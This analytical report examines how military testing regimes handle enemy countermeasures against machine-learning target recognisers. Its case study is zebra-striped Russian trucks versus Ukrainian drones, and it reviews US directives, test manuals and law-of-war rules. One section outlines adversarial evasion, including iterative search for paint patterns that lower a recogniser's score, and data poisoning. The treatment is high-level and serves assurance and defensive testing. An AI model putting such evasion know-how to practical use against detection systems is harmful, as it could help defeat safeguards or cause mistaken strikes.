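# Where natural variation ends and deliberate attack begins in military AI threat models

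## Two kinds of test evidence, and the enemy actions that fall between them

Many weapons now rely on machine learning to find and recognise their targets. Their software learns from example pictures how to distinguish a tank from a tractor. Before an armed force fields such a weapon, somebody has to argue that it works well enough, usually with evidence from two kinds of test. In one, testers run the system under the conditions they expect in use and count the failures. In the other, specialists attack the system to see whether they can make it fail. An enemy can also do many things that don't fit neatly into either kind of test, such as repainting a vehicle or waiting for fog.

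In a recent case, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in bold, contrasting stripes began to circulate on social media in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes at least two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. The white seems to be painted over the usual dark green, perhaps with some black added.

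The crews had reason to try something. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Ukraine had stepped up drone attacks on supply traffic as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, using drones that included the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene attack drone with a reported price of $6,000. Its cameras pick up a target from 300 to 500 metres away on average, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, and software helps to recognise it. As late as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) judged that neither side had used AI drones at scale. By September 2026, Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to a defence source cited in Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026).

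Accounts differ on how much the Hornet does without a person. Rozouvan describes autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, while a spokesman for Brave1, the initiative behind many of Ukraine's battlefield innovations, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. Both accounts may be right, because an operator can choose an object that the software has flagged and leave the final dive to the drone. Recognition would still matter, since the operator may never notice a truck that the software doesn't flag. Newdick supposes that the paint is meant for this search phase.

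### What people said about the stripes, and what nobody has measured

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images used to train the software. He added that a person easily sees through the disguise, and that retraining the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks would solve the problem until the paint scheme changed. The Brave1 spokesman said that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give specifics.

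Others doubt that the stripes do much. A Russian military blogger quoted in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, thought they were unlikely to affect modern algorithms but said combat experience would settle the question. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the paint would not hinder his crews in any way, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). But a serving commander has good reason to say that in public, and he was talking about whether Ukraine can destroy the trucks. A human pilot with a good video link can do that regardless of how the paint affects recognition software.

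The case is good evidence that an enemy will change its appearance with recognition software in mind, but it doesn't show how well that works. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the effect. The photographs show that crews painted some trucks, but not how many drones flew over striped and plain trucks or how many trucks of each kind the software picked out.

### How a recogniser learns, and what a shift does to it

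A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each point. An image recogniser is a long calculation that turns this grid into a score for each label on its list, such as "truck" or "car". The scores depend on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. These are more or less arbitrary at first, so the scores are worthless. The developers then put in a picture whose label they know, compare the scores with the right answer, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with a great many pictures.

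Nobody tells the program which features matter. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that the algorithm itself learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with the labels. If most of the Russian trucks in the training pictures are forest green and many carry the letter Z, then green paint and a Z are useful clues, and the finished recogniser may depend heavily on them. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys' group, calls this weakness "brittleness": the model relies on very specific features and does badly without them. A person can recognise a striped truck because they have seen trucks in many colours and know that the paint doesn't matter.

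In Humphreys' remark, "distribution" means everything that can turn up, together with how often each thing does. For a fair die, it is six faces with a probability of one sixth each. For a drone's camera, it would be every image the camera might record over all its flights, including how often it would show green trucks on dry asphalt, half hidden by trees, or in snow. Nobody can write out that whole list, but people can sample from it by flying the drone and recording. The pictures in any training or test set are samples from some distribution, even if nobody thought about which one.

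A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The proportions of familiar inputs may change, as when winter raises the share of pictures with snow from a twentieth to half. New kinds of input may also appear. An input unlike those the model was trained on is an out-of-distribution input, and a zebra-striped truck was very probably one in May 2026.

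This can cause errors because training adjusts the parameters until the answers are right for the training pictures, and that accuracy mostly carries over only to similar pictures. When a picture is very different from all of them, the software still computes a score, but training hasn't determined what that score should be. Stripes put strong edges across the door and the tyres, where no training truck had any, and they break up the large patch of dark green. If the score for "truck" drops from 0.9 to 0.3 (invented figures) and the software reports only objects that score above 0.5, the drone won't report the truck, even though a human would find it the most conspicuous thing on the road.

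Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would bring the truck back, but it would also bring in many other things. De Cubber gives the example of a recogniser for military buses, which nobody wants to generalise to school buses. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, similarly says in the Modern Ghana reprint that a system retrained too heavily on one striped pattern may start to flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. So "failure" covers both missed targets and false alarms, and any test has to specify which it counts.

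The same paint can be a large distribution shift for a drone's visible-light camera and hardly any shift for its thermal camera. Marijan and Newdick both point out that repainting a truck may transform its appearance in visible light but change little in the infrared, where a thermal camera picks up the heat of the engine and body. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, notes, however, that crews might combine the stripes with thermal camouflage, or that the paint itself might lower the heat signature.

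### Trials drawn at random

A random-sample claim says that a system fails at no more than a given rate, based on trials drawn at random from the conditions expected in use. An example is "This drone misses fewer than 1% of the trucks it flies over." The simplest way to support such a claim is to run a number of these trials and see no failures.

Let p be the true, unknown failure rate and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. A drone with p = 0.01 is just bad enough to make the claim "under 1% failures" false. Its chance of no failures is 0.99 in one trial, about 0.37 in 100 and 0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495 in 299. A drone with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. So if 299 trials produce no failures, either the failure rate is below 1% or something has happened that had less than a one-in-twenty chance. Testers therefore say that about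 300 trials without a failure support "under 1% failures" at 95% confidence.

The 95% means that a drone that fails at least 1% of the time would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular drone fails less than 1% of the time, which also depends on what one believed about the drone beforehand. The number of failure-free trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate in question: 59 for 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. If one trial fails, supporting "under 1%" takes 473 trials in total.

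It is easier to assume that trials are independent than to make them so. Three hundred video frames from one pass over one truck are much closer to one trial than to three hundred, because whatever makes the recogniser fail on the first frame will probably still be there in the second. Photographs collected because they were easy to get are not a random sample, however many there are.

The most important assumption is that conditions in use resemble those in the test sample. The calculation bounds the failure rate only for the mix of conditions that the testers drew from. Suppose they sampled fairly from Russian road traffic in April 2026 and got their 299 trials without a failure. The claim was then well supported for April's traffic. When crews start painting their trucks white in May, the drone is unchanged and the arithmetic is still correct, but the claim no longer applies to the trucks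 on the road.

### The most damaging attack in a set

A worst-case claim is a statement that a system withstands any attack within a stated set of enemy actions, however often those actions occur. Making one requires writing down the set first. It might be every way of painting a truck that divides its surface into fifty panels and gives each panel one of twenty colours. That comes to 20^50 patterns, roughly a 1 with 65 zeros after it, which is too many to try, so testers run a search. They start with a pattern, note the recogniser's score for "truck", work out which change of colours would lower the score, make that change and repeat. This is like training in reverse, with the parameters held fixed and the paint adjusted to make the answer worse. This kind of attack is called evasion, which means deliberately presenting inputs that make a deployed model give a wrong answer.

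One pattern that fools the recogniser is enough to refute a worst-case claim, even if that pattern is one in 10^65 and a random sample would never have found it. A search that finds nothing supports the claim only as far as the search was good, because a poor search can find nothing even when the recogniser is vulnerable. Certainty would require an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof. Because a worst-case claim doesn't measure how often failures occur, a commander can't use it to estimate how many trucks the drones will miss next week.

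A worst-case claim depends on which attacks are in the set being searched. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses only patterns made of cells in a limited palette, because many earlier attack patterns were conspicuous, unlike established camouflage, or hard to reproduce in real pigments and textiles. That restriction is sensible if the aim is to find patterns an army might actually wear. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) produces its camouflage by altering digital images, and acknowledges that its method does not explicitly model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint. Some of its patterns did carry over to the physical world. But a drone circling a truck sees it from changing viewpoints, and a worst-case claim based only on attacks of this kind would not be backed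 by a search over those viewpoints.

### Why the striped truck fits neither claim comfortably

An assurance argument brings such claims together in a written, structured case that links each one to its evidence. For a truck-hunting drone, the top claim might be that it finds enemy trucks reliably enough for a given mission. The argument would support this with a random-sample claim and its trial records, a worst-case claim and its attack set and search results, and the assumptions on which each depends. A reader should be able to follow any line of the argument to a test that somebody ran.

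It is unclear where the striped truck belongs in that document. The person responsible for the random trials can say with some justification that deliberate deception is a matter for the attack team. The attack team can reply that armies have always used camouflage and that it is part of the normal range of appearances. Researchers are also divided. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) treats camouflage on military vehicles as a case of domain shift, another name for distribution shift, while *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* treats it as an attack. Both are reasonable ways to study it, but in an assurance argument the risk is that each team leaves it to the other.

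The random-sample claim is hard to extend to striped trucks because the testers would have to decide how many to include. Suppose about 1% of trucks have stripes, so the testers include three in their 299 trials, and all three go well. At the same 95% confidence, three clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 63%, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. The overall figure of "under 1%" would still be correct for that mix, but the testers would know almost nothing about how the recogniser handles stripes. That might be tolerable for most conditions, since rare ones tend to stay rare, and frost doesn't become more common because the recogniser fails on it. But Russian transport units decide how many of their trucks have stripes. If the recogniser fails on striped trucks, more crews will paint stripes, and the share of striped trucks will rise.

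The worst-case claim avoids the question of frequency but depends on whether anybody thought of this paint. Both of the attack methods above favour patterns that do not stand out to people, because soldiers normally want to hide from people too. The Russian crews gave that up by making their trucks far more conspicuous than plain ones, and Newdick notes that the scheme has value only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a remote sensor. An attack set built around plausible military camouflage could easily leave out broad white stripes on a dark truck.

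If the set included every possible coat of paint, I suspect few present recognisers would pass. For most of them the claim would be false, and the assurance argument would have to do without it. The test would also measure the wrong thing, because a recogniser could fail against the single worst pattern in that enormous set and still find nearly every truck in Ukraine, including the striped ones. There is no sign that the crews had access to the Hornet's software or ran any search against it. They seem to have painted what they thought might work.

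### Four groups of cases

The striped truck is an example of what this report calls an enemy-chosen shift, meaning a distribution shift that an enemy causes deliberately. It is also a countermeasure, the usual military word for anything an enemy does to make a weapon or sensor work less well. Enemy-chosen shifts fall into four groups, which challenge different parts of the two claims.

Camouflage changes how a real target looks. Besides the trucks, the best-known recent example is the Russian bombers seen with tyres laid across their wings in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on it. Moore gave no figures either, but was describing how models behave rather than guessing what the Russians intended.

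Decoys do the opposite, making something that is not a target look like one. RFE/RL notes that Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. The resulting error is a false alarm, which a test that measures only missed targets would not detect. A good decoy need not be out of distribution, because it works by resembling the training images.

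When an enemy times an attack for fog, the images show ordinary fog, and nothing in them reveals that the enemy chose the weather. The testers may even have sampled fog exactly as often as it occurs in that region. But the enemy changes the condition share, the fraction of encounters that take place under a given condition. If there is fog one hour in twenty and the enemy moves only in those hours, every encounter happens in fog.

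The last group is new equipment and tactics, much of which is unrelated to recognition software. Newdick recalls the Russian trucks that carried logs as improvised armour early in the war, and the cages, nets and spikes that later covered tanks on both sides. Crews added these to stop warheads, but they also change a vehicle's outline. Tactics can change the mix of targets without changing any vehicle. Kolesnyk expects Russian supplies to move to the roads as Ukraine destroys major transport hubs, which would give drones more trucks and fuel tankers to find. An enemy chose all of these changes, but an attack team that looked only for attempts to fool the recogniser would have no reason to include them in the test set.

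## What official testing rules say about countermeasures, camouflage and decoys

If the random-trial team and the attack team can each leave the striped truck to the other, the official testing rules ought to settle which team tests it. The two most relevant documents are American. Directive 3000.09 sets policy for autonomy in weapons, and Manual 5000.101 sets out how operational testers should evaluate systems that use AI. Both require tests against some kind of enemy action. Neither assigns the truck to just one team, and the manual, read literally, assigns it to both.

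### The wording of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find possible targets, point them out to the operator and steer the final approach. If a human always authorises a Hornet's strike, as the Brave1 spokesman said, the Hornet would be semi-autonomous by this definition. The testing requirements apply to both types.

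The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testing to ensure that such weapons would function as anticipated in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries", enemies that change their behaviour in response. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps those words and adds "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires less certainty, since testing must now provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will function this way rather than "ensure" it. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023), so the drafters probably added the words about countermeasures to spell out an existing requirement.

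The new wording combines elements of worst-case and random-sample claims. It refers to a set of enemy actions, as a worst-case claim must, though only in very general terms. But it requires the weapon to function as anticipated with sufficient confidence, rather than to withstand every action in the set. That is closer to the language of a random-sample claim, though the wording gives no failure rate or confidence level. A programme could try to meet the requirement by measuring a failure rate against a simulated enemy, searching for damaging attacks, or doing some of both.

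The directive's glossary is clearer about failure, which it defines as any loss of intended function. The listed causes include human error, coding errors, jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), decoys, "other enemy countermeasures or actions" and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The list is not new, since the Federation of American Scientists quoted its opening in almost the same words when the first directive came out. Under this definition, if a decoy fools the recogniser, the weapon has failed, just as it would have through a coding error. A contractor would struggle to exclude the result from the failure count on the grounds that an enemy caused it.

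However, the directive defines minimising failures narrowly, as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target. The rules therefore apply more strongly to decoys than to camouflage. A missile that hits an aircraft painted on concrete seems to qualify as an unintended engagement, since the commander meant to hit a real one. A drone that flies past a truck camouflaged with stripes has also failed, but it has engaged nothing, so the definition covers its failure only through the reference to mission objectives.

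### What "realistic and practicable" leaves out

The glossary defines neither adjective. In ordinary use, "practicable" describes what an enemy can do with its money, materials and knowledge. White paint would count as practicable, but the single worst of the 20^50 paint patterns probably wouldn't if finding it takes a copy of the recogniser and the enemy has none.

Judging what is "realistic" means predicting what an enemy would choose to do, and that prediction can easily be wrong. In April 2026, for example, a test planner could reasonably have ruled out white stripes as unrealistic.

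The older word, "adaptive", by contrast, suggests a longer list of countermeasures. An enemy adapts after it has met the weapon, so a list based on what it did beforehand will be too short. A sensible reading of the directive, though not the only possible one, is that testers should include whatever an enemy could easily do once it knew that software was looking for its trucks, even if no army had yet done it.

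Several officials share the decision. The armed services run the tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's operational testing office, oversees the standards for realistic operational tests and approves the test plans of major programmes. For autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories, three senior officials check the test plans before formal development, and a slightly different three check the results before fielding. The Department of Defense describes the enemy in different words for different purposes, which gives these people room to disagree:

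| Wording in the 2023 directive | What it governs | How it applies to a striped truck |
|---|---|---|
| "realistic and practicable countermeasures" | The confidence that testing has to provide | Covered if officials think that crews could and would paint trucks this way |
| "adaptive adversaries" | The aim of the test programme as a whole | Covered, because crews who repaint trucks to fool drones are adapting |
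| "possible adversary actions" | What the senior officials verify before development and fielding | Covered, because painting a truck is plainly possible |
| "expected adversarial countermeasures" | Whether an earlier approval extends to a modified weapon | Covered only once somebody expects it |
| "adversarial attacks and spoofing" | How developers must design the AI | Covered if paint is an attack; otherwise it falls under the "real-world settings" that the same sentence mentions |

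"Possible" is much wider than "realistic and practicable", so a test plan could satisfy the general policy and still disappoint a senior official who reads "possible adversary actions" literally. It would help that official if the assurance argument included a list of the countermeasures left out as unrealistic, with the reason for each. The official could then dispute the reasons before fielding, while there is still time to change the test plan.

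### When the enemy changes and the weapon does not

Under the directive, a modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from the original's that the approval no longer covers it. This is the directive's clearest indication that expected countermeasures are part of what officials approved.

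But the clause applies to modified weapons, and repainting the trucks does not modify the weapon. On a literal reading, an American autonomous drone hunting the trucks would keep its approval even if it now missed half of them. If the developers retrained the drone on pictures of striped trucks, it might need a new review because its algorithm had changed. This problem would not arise with a semi-autonomous drone, which needs no senior review.

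Other parts of the directive do apply to a weapon that has not been modified. The services must arrange monitoring that identifies when a change in the operational environment calls for more testing. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, the senior officials must also verify that somebody is watching for changes in its "data inputs", which is close to a description of distribution shift. Commanders must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing, so a commander who knows that the tests included only plain trucks arguably has a reason to hold back from using it when most of the traffic has stripes. Even so, the stated purpose of most of this monitoring is to avoid unintended engagements and interference by unauthorised people, and those responsible for preventing these two problems could let a rise in missed trucks continue for some time.

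The directive's remedy for surprises is fast retraining. Tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data, and developers of an autonomous weapon must have demonstrated this before fielding. This requirement concerns how long a failure lasts once somebody has noticed it, which neither a random-sample claim nor a worst-case claim covers. Humphreys suggested the same remedy for the stripes.

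Retraining is only part of the delay. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that testing and checking a new version can take longer than developing the next one. They add that a small change to the training data can alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so testers can't check only the striped trucks and assume that everything else still works. The directive requires tests of later changes, chiefly to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A retrained recogniser might pass such a test because it still doesn't mistake buses for targets, but the test would not show how well it now finds striped trucks.

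Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review happens during development instead of at the end. An adviser with recent field experience could then tell developers about changes the enemy has made, such as new paint, before they finalise the training set. However, the advisers would give input at the company's discretion, so a firm could ignore a countermeasure that was inconvenient to address.

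### Whether the 2026 review changed the text

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered another update to the directive. It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue it, until 3 September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as pending on 24 July. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still linked to the 2023 directive and described its two-stage senior review as current. No report of a new text seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 wording is probably still in force. Readers can check the Pentagon's list of current directives before citing it.

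The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. An assurance argument for a weapon that takes several years to develop may have to satisfy more than one version of the directive, so it should state the date of the version it relies on.

The White House memorandum defines reliability and robustness separately, while the directive treats them as one idea. Reliability is performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", which is close to what a random-sample claim supports. Robustness is maintaining a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. That would cover a striped truck, but it is not a worst-case claim, because a system can cope with a variety of circumstances and still fail in the most damaging one.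 If the updated directive adopts these terms, "robust" could become the official label for what lies between a random-sample claim and a worst-case claim, without anyone having said how to test for it.

Some in Congress worry that the update will weaken testing. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, asking how the Pentagon would protect American troops, allies and civilians if it fielded weapons faster. He raised the possibility that an adversary might deliberately cause a hastily fielded weapon to hit friendly forces or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict American bases or overflight. The enemy would then be trying to cause a false alarm in a particular place, rather than to hide its own forces. A test that counts how often decoys draw fire, but doesn't record what the weapon hits, would miss most of the harm.

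Horowitz, by then out of government, was less concerned about the update and trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NOTUS also reported that a Senate defence bill that had not yet reached the floor would put some of the directive's testing protocols for fully autonomous weapons into law. Its requirements include having the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. That would give outsiders more evidence about the tests but would not determine which test should include camouflage.

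### Two test efforts with a claim to the same truck

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers two kinds of testing. In an operational test, typical users operate the complete system under realistic conditions, including a simulated enemy. Live-fire testing began with shooting real munitions at real vehicles to find out how well the vehicles survive and how much damage a weapon does. For systems that use AI, the manual extends live-fire testing to attacks on the AI itself.

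Under the manual, a model's data falls into four sets. Developers adjust the model's parameters on a training set and use a validation set to tune the training process. They share a test set with the testers, so that both evaluate the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, independent set to themselves, and it may not contain any examples from the other three. It must represent the conditions of use and include "out-of-distribution samples" to demonstrate robustness to "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". In 2026, a photograph of a zebra-striped truck would fit that description.

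The manual doesn't say how many such pictures testers should include, and the overall failure rate depends heavily on that number. For example, a recogniser might miss 1% of familiar trucks and 40% of unfamiliar ones (invented figures). It would then miss about 1.4% of all trucks if 10 pictures in 1,000 showed unfamiliar ones, and 4.9% if 100 did. Neither figure predicts the failure rate in the field, because the testers chose the mix. They would have to report the results for unfamiliar trucks separately, and this would show only that the recogniser does badly on the unfamiliar trucks they thought to include.

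Under the manual, the independent set draws on pre-existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning. Scenarios from 2025 could describe a Russian supply convoy in great detail without anyone having imagined it in white and green stripes. The manual allows the set to grow over time but does not require it, listing this among the things that testing of the model "may include".

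Live-fire testing could also cover the truck, because it must include evasion and other attacks such as data poisoning, which means tampering with the data that developers use to train or test a model. The Department of Defense defines evasion as a "deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive AI systems" so that they malfunction or give inaccurate results, and one of its examples is fooling automated detection systems. The definition applies however the attackers found their method, even if they ran no search and had no access to the model. The stripes therefore count as evasion if Russian crews painted them to confuse recognition software, as seems likely.

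The truck is therefore out-of-distribution because of its appearance, and it also counts as evasion because of the purpose behind that appearance. If a unit had painted identical stripes for a parade, the truck would only be out-of-distribution. Decoys are evasion if the enemy built them to deceive the software, even if they look just like the training pictures. Logs that crews mount as armour are not evasion, since nobody meant to deceive anything, but they may well be out-of-distribution. An attack timed for fog is harder to classify. Waiting for bad weather is deliberate, and the enemy may be counting on the recogniser to fail, but it is a stretch to call the wait an attempt to "manipulate or deceive" the software. The fog itself may already be in the ordinary test data, so both efforts would have some excuse for ignoring the enemy's part.

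Both teams could also ignore the striped truck, and each could cite a paragraph of the manual in support. The operational testers could point out that live-fire testing must cover evasion, while evaluating the model "in the presence of adversarial attacks" is optional in their own work. The live-fire team, if it thinks of evasion as something that specialists compute, could reply that unusual vehicles belong in the independent dataset.

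Overlap would be less dangerous but could still confuse a reader. For example, the operational testers might find that the recogniser picks out 19 of 20 striped trucks, while the live-fire team finds one pattern of stripes that defeats it every time. Both results could be correct, but a summary that quoted only one would make the weapon look sound or useless, depending on which it quoted.

A programme can avoid most of this in its own paperwork. The manual calls for a test strategy that covers both efforts, and for an integrated test team that includes experts in AI or autonomy. The strategy must list the measures that testers will need to repeat as the "rapidly changing threat environment" develops, and include a plan for monitoring changes that may require more tests. The strategy could also name the team responsible for each countermeasure, though the manual doesn't require this. It is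 hard for outsiders to find out whether programmes do this because US test reports were removed from public view in 2026.

The manual also concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, as they do with the truck recogniser. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The Department intended to update the manual once test procedures for these had matured. A drone might use a supervised recogniser to find trucks, a generative model to describe the scene to its operator, and a flight controller that learned by trial and error. White stripes might cause errors in the first two, and a net across the road might defeat the third, but the manual's procedures would apply only to the recogniser.

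The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, and its current status is also worth checking before anyone relies on it. It draws part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, and the 2026 memorandum requires the Pentagon to bring all relevant policies into line with its terms. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, and those methods could eventually replace some of the manual's procedures.

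### Developmental tests and the British standard

The manual covers only operational and live-fire testing, which tend to come late. In 2025 the Pentagon also published guidebooks on developmental testing, which happens while engineers can still change the design. The guidebooks are advisory, but the directive requires realistic developmental testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. This stage is the best time to find out that a recogniser depends on green paint, because the engineers can still collect more varied pictures. But a good result at this stage applies to an unfinished system, so the assurance argument would also require later evidence about the weapon that troops will use.

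Britain's counterpart to the American directive is Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites version 1.1, of 13 November 2024, for the standard of "appropriate human oversight". The American directive similarly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under either standard, an operator who sees the image in time can refuse to strike a decoy or civilian lorry that sets off a false alarm, but can't make up for a truck that the software never flags. British and American programmes therefore both need test evidence on missed targets.

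### Lawful deception and weapons reviews

The law of war is more definite about camouflage and decoys than the testing rules are. Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits "ruses of war". A ruse is an act meant to mislead an enemy, or to make the enemy act recklessly, without breaking any rule of the law of war. The article's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it is a party to the Hague Regulations of 1907, which also permit ruses.

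The treaty contrasts ruses with perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by first inviting their trust in a legal protection and then betraying it. Soldiers who pretend to be wounded so that they can ambush whoever approaches are acting perfidiously. Painting stripes on a truck isn't perfidy, because stripes don't signal any protected status. A red cross on an ammunition truck does, and the treaty separately forbids misuse of that emblem. Testers can't leave out the false red cross merely because it is illegal, since some armies break the law. But they should test it separately from the stripes, because the right response to an apparent ambulance is to hold fire, and a recogniser trained to disregard red crosses could get medics and patients killed.

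Article 36 requires states that are party to the protocol, including Britain, to determine whether a new weapon's use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has reviewed the legality of weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, as Wood and Hamilton explain, and its current rules require these reviews. The legal review is separate from testing and from the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

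The law expressly allows camouflage and decoys, so a legal reviewer should treat them as part of the normal circumstances of a weapon's use and not assume that the enemy will give them up. The enemy's use of these tactics does not excuse the attacker. If a retrained recogniser starts to flag striped delivery vans, the people who field it remain responsible for distinguishing civilian vehicles from military ones.

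The legal reviewer mainly needs to know whether camouflage and decoys make the weapon more likely to strike civilians, either because the recogniser mistakes civilians for disguised targets or because a decoy draws a warhead towards people nearby. That requires false-alarm rates measured with camouflage and decoys present, and some record of what stood near the decoys. Results on missed targets matter less to the reviewer, because missing a striped truck breaks no law. Wood and Hamilton note that the legal review, the senior review and the test programme all draw on the same evidence. If the operational testers and the live-fire team have each left the striped trucks to the other, the lawyers will have no results on them.

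## How to tell a natural change from an enemy's choice

Manual 5000.101 classifies a case partly by how it looks and partly by why somebody made it, so two test teams can both be responsible for the same striped truck. To put each case in only one category, an evaluator needs a single rule for separating natural changes from attacks, preferably one that doesn't depend on knowing the enemy's intent.

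Four tests could separate a natural change from an enemy's choice. Under the intent test, a case is an enemy's choice if somebody meant to defeat the system. Under the form test, it is one if the input is a crafted pattern and not an ordinary object. Under the optimisation test, it is one if somebody tuned the input against this particular model. Under the response test, it is one if a weakness to the condition would make that condition more common.

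The four tests give the same result in easy cases. Under all four, a paint pattern that specialists computed against a stolen copy of the recogniser counts as the enemy's choice, and a snowfall that nobody waited for counts as natural. The tests give different results in three harder cases. Crews may hang camouflage netting designed decades ago to fool human eyes. They may fit armour cages that are meant to stop drones but also change a vehicle's outline. Civilians near a supply road may change their habits to avoid being struck, for instance by giving up vans, travelling at night or tying white sheets to their cars.

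| Case | Did someone mean to defeat the system? | Is it a crafted pattern? | Did someone tune it against this model? | Would it spread if the system had a weakness there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old netting | The designers did not; the crews might | Yes, but it is also standard equipment | No | Yes, if crews have spare nets |
| Armour cages | They meant to defeat the warhead, not the recogniser | No | No | Yes, but it may spread anyway |
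| Civilian habits | They meant to stay alive | No | No | Usually the reverse |

### Intent and the safety engineers

Engineers already use intent to separate security from safety. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared definitions of the two words in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications. They found inconsistencies and overlaps, and proposed a common framework. Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, summarises the framework as distinguishing risks by intent and origin. Security risks are malicious, come from the environment and may harm the system, while safety risks are accidental, come from the system and may harm the environment.

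Under this scheme, a truck painted to fool drones is a security risk, and a drone that hits a school bus because of a coding error is a safety risk. A van driver who has started travelling at night fits neither description, because the driver is neither malicious nor part of the system. Yet the likely harm is a mistaken strike, which is what safety engineers try to prevent.

Karanikas objects that attackers may be inside a system, that the environment can set off a safety disaster, as at Fukushima in 2011, and that many accidents begin with something a person did on purpose. Karanikas therefore judges intent by the outcome a person wanted, not by whether the action was deliberate. By that test, any confusion the cages cause in the recogniser is clearly accidental, because crews fit them deliberately but do so to stop a warhead. If a crew hears that drones tend to overlook caged vehicles and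 keeps its cage for that reason, the same failure becomes malicious, even though the vehicle, the picture and the failure rate have not changed. Captured orders might reveal such a change of motive in one unit, but rarely in time for anyone planning a test.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety from security without reference to intent. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) takes up this distinction. It is easier to apply, but it does not separate natural changes from an enemy's choices. Fog counts as a security matter whether or not an enemy waited for it, since it degrades the drone's pictures either way.

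### Form and the knocked-over stop sign

An evaluator can apply a test of form by looking only at the picture, without knowing anyone's intent. But a natural change and an attack can produce the same picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised research that assumed attackers would restrict themselves to small changes, such as subtle alterations to a stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss the sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also knocks signs over, and a photograph of the fallen sign may not show the cause.

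The form test also fails for netting, but for a different reason. Designers deliberately created its pattern, but armies have stocked it for decades and it is now among the most ordinary military equipment.

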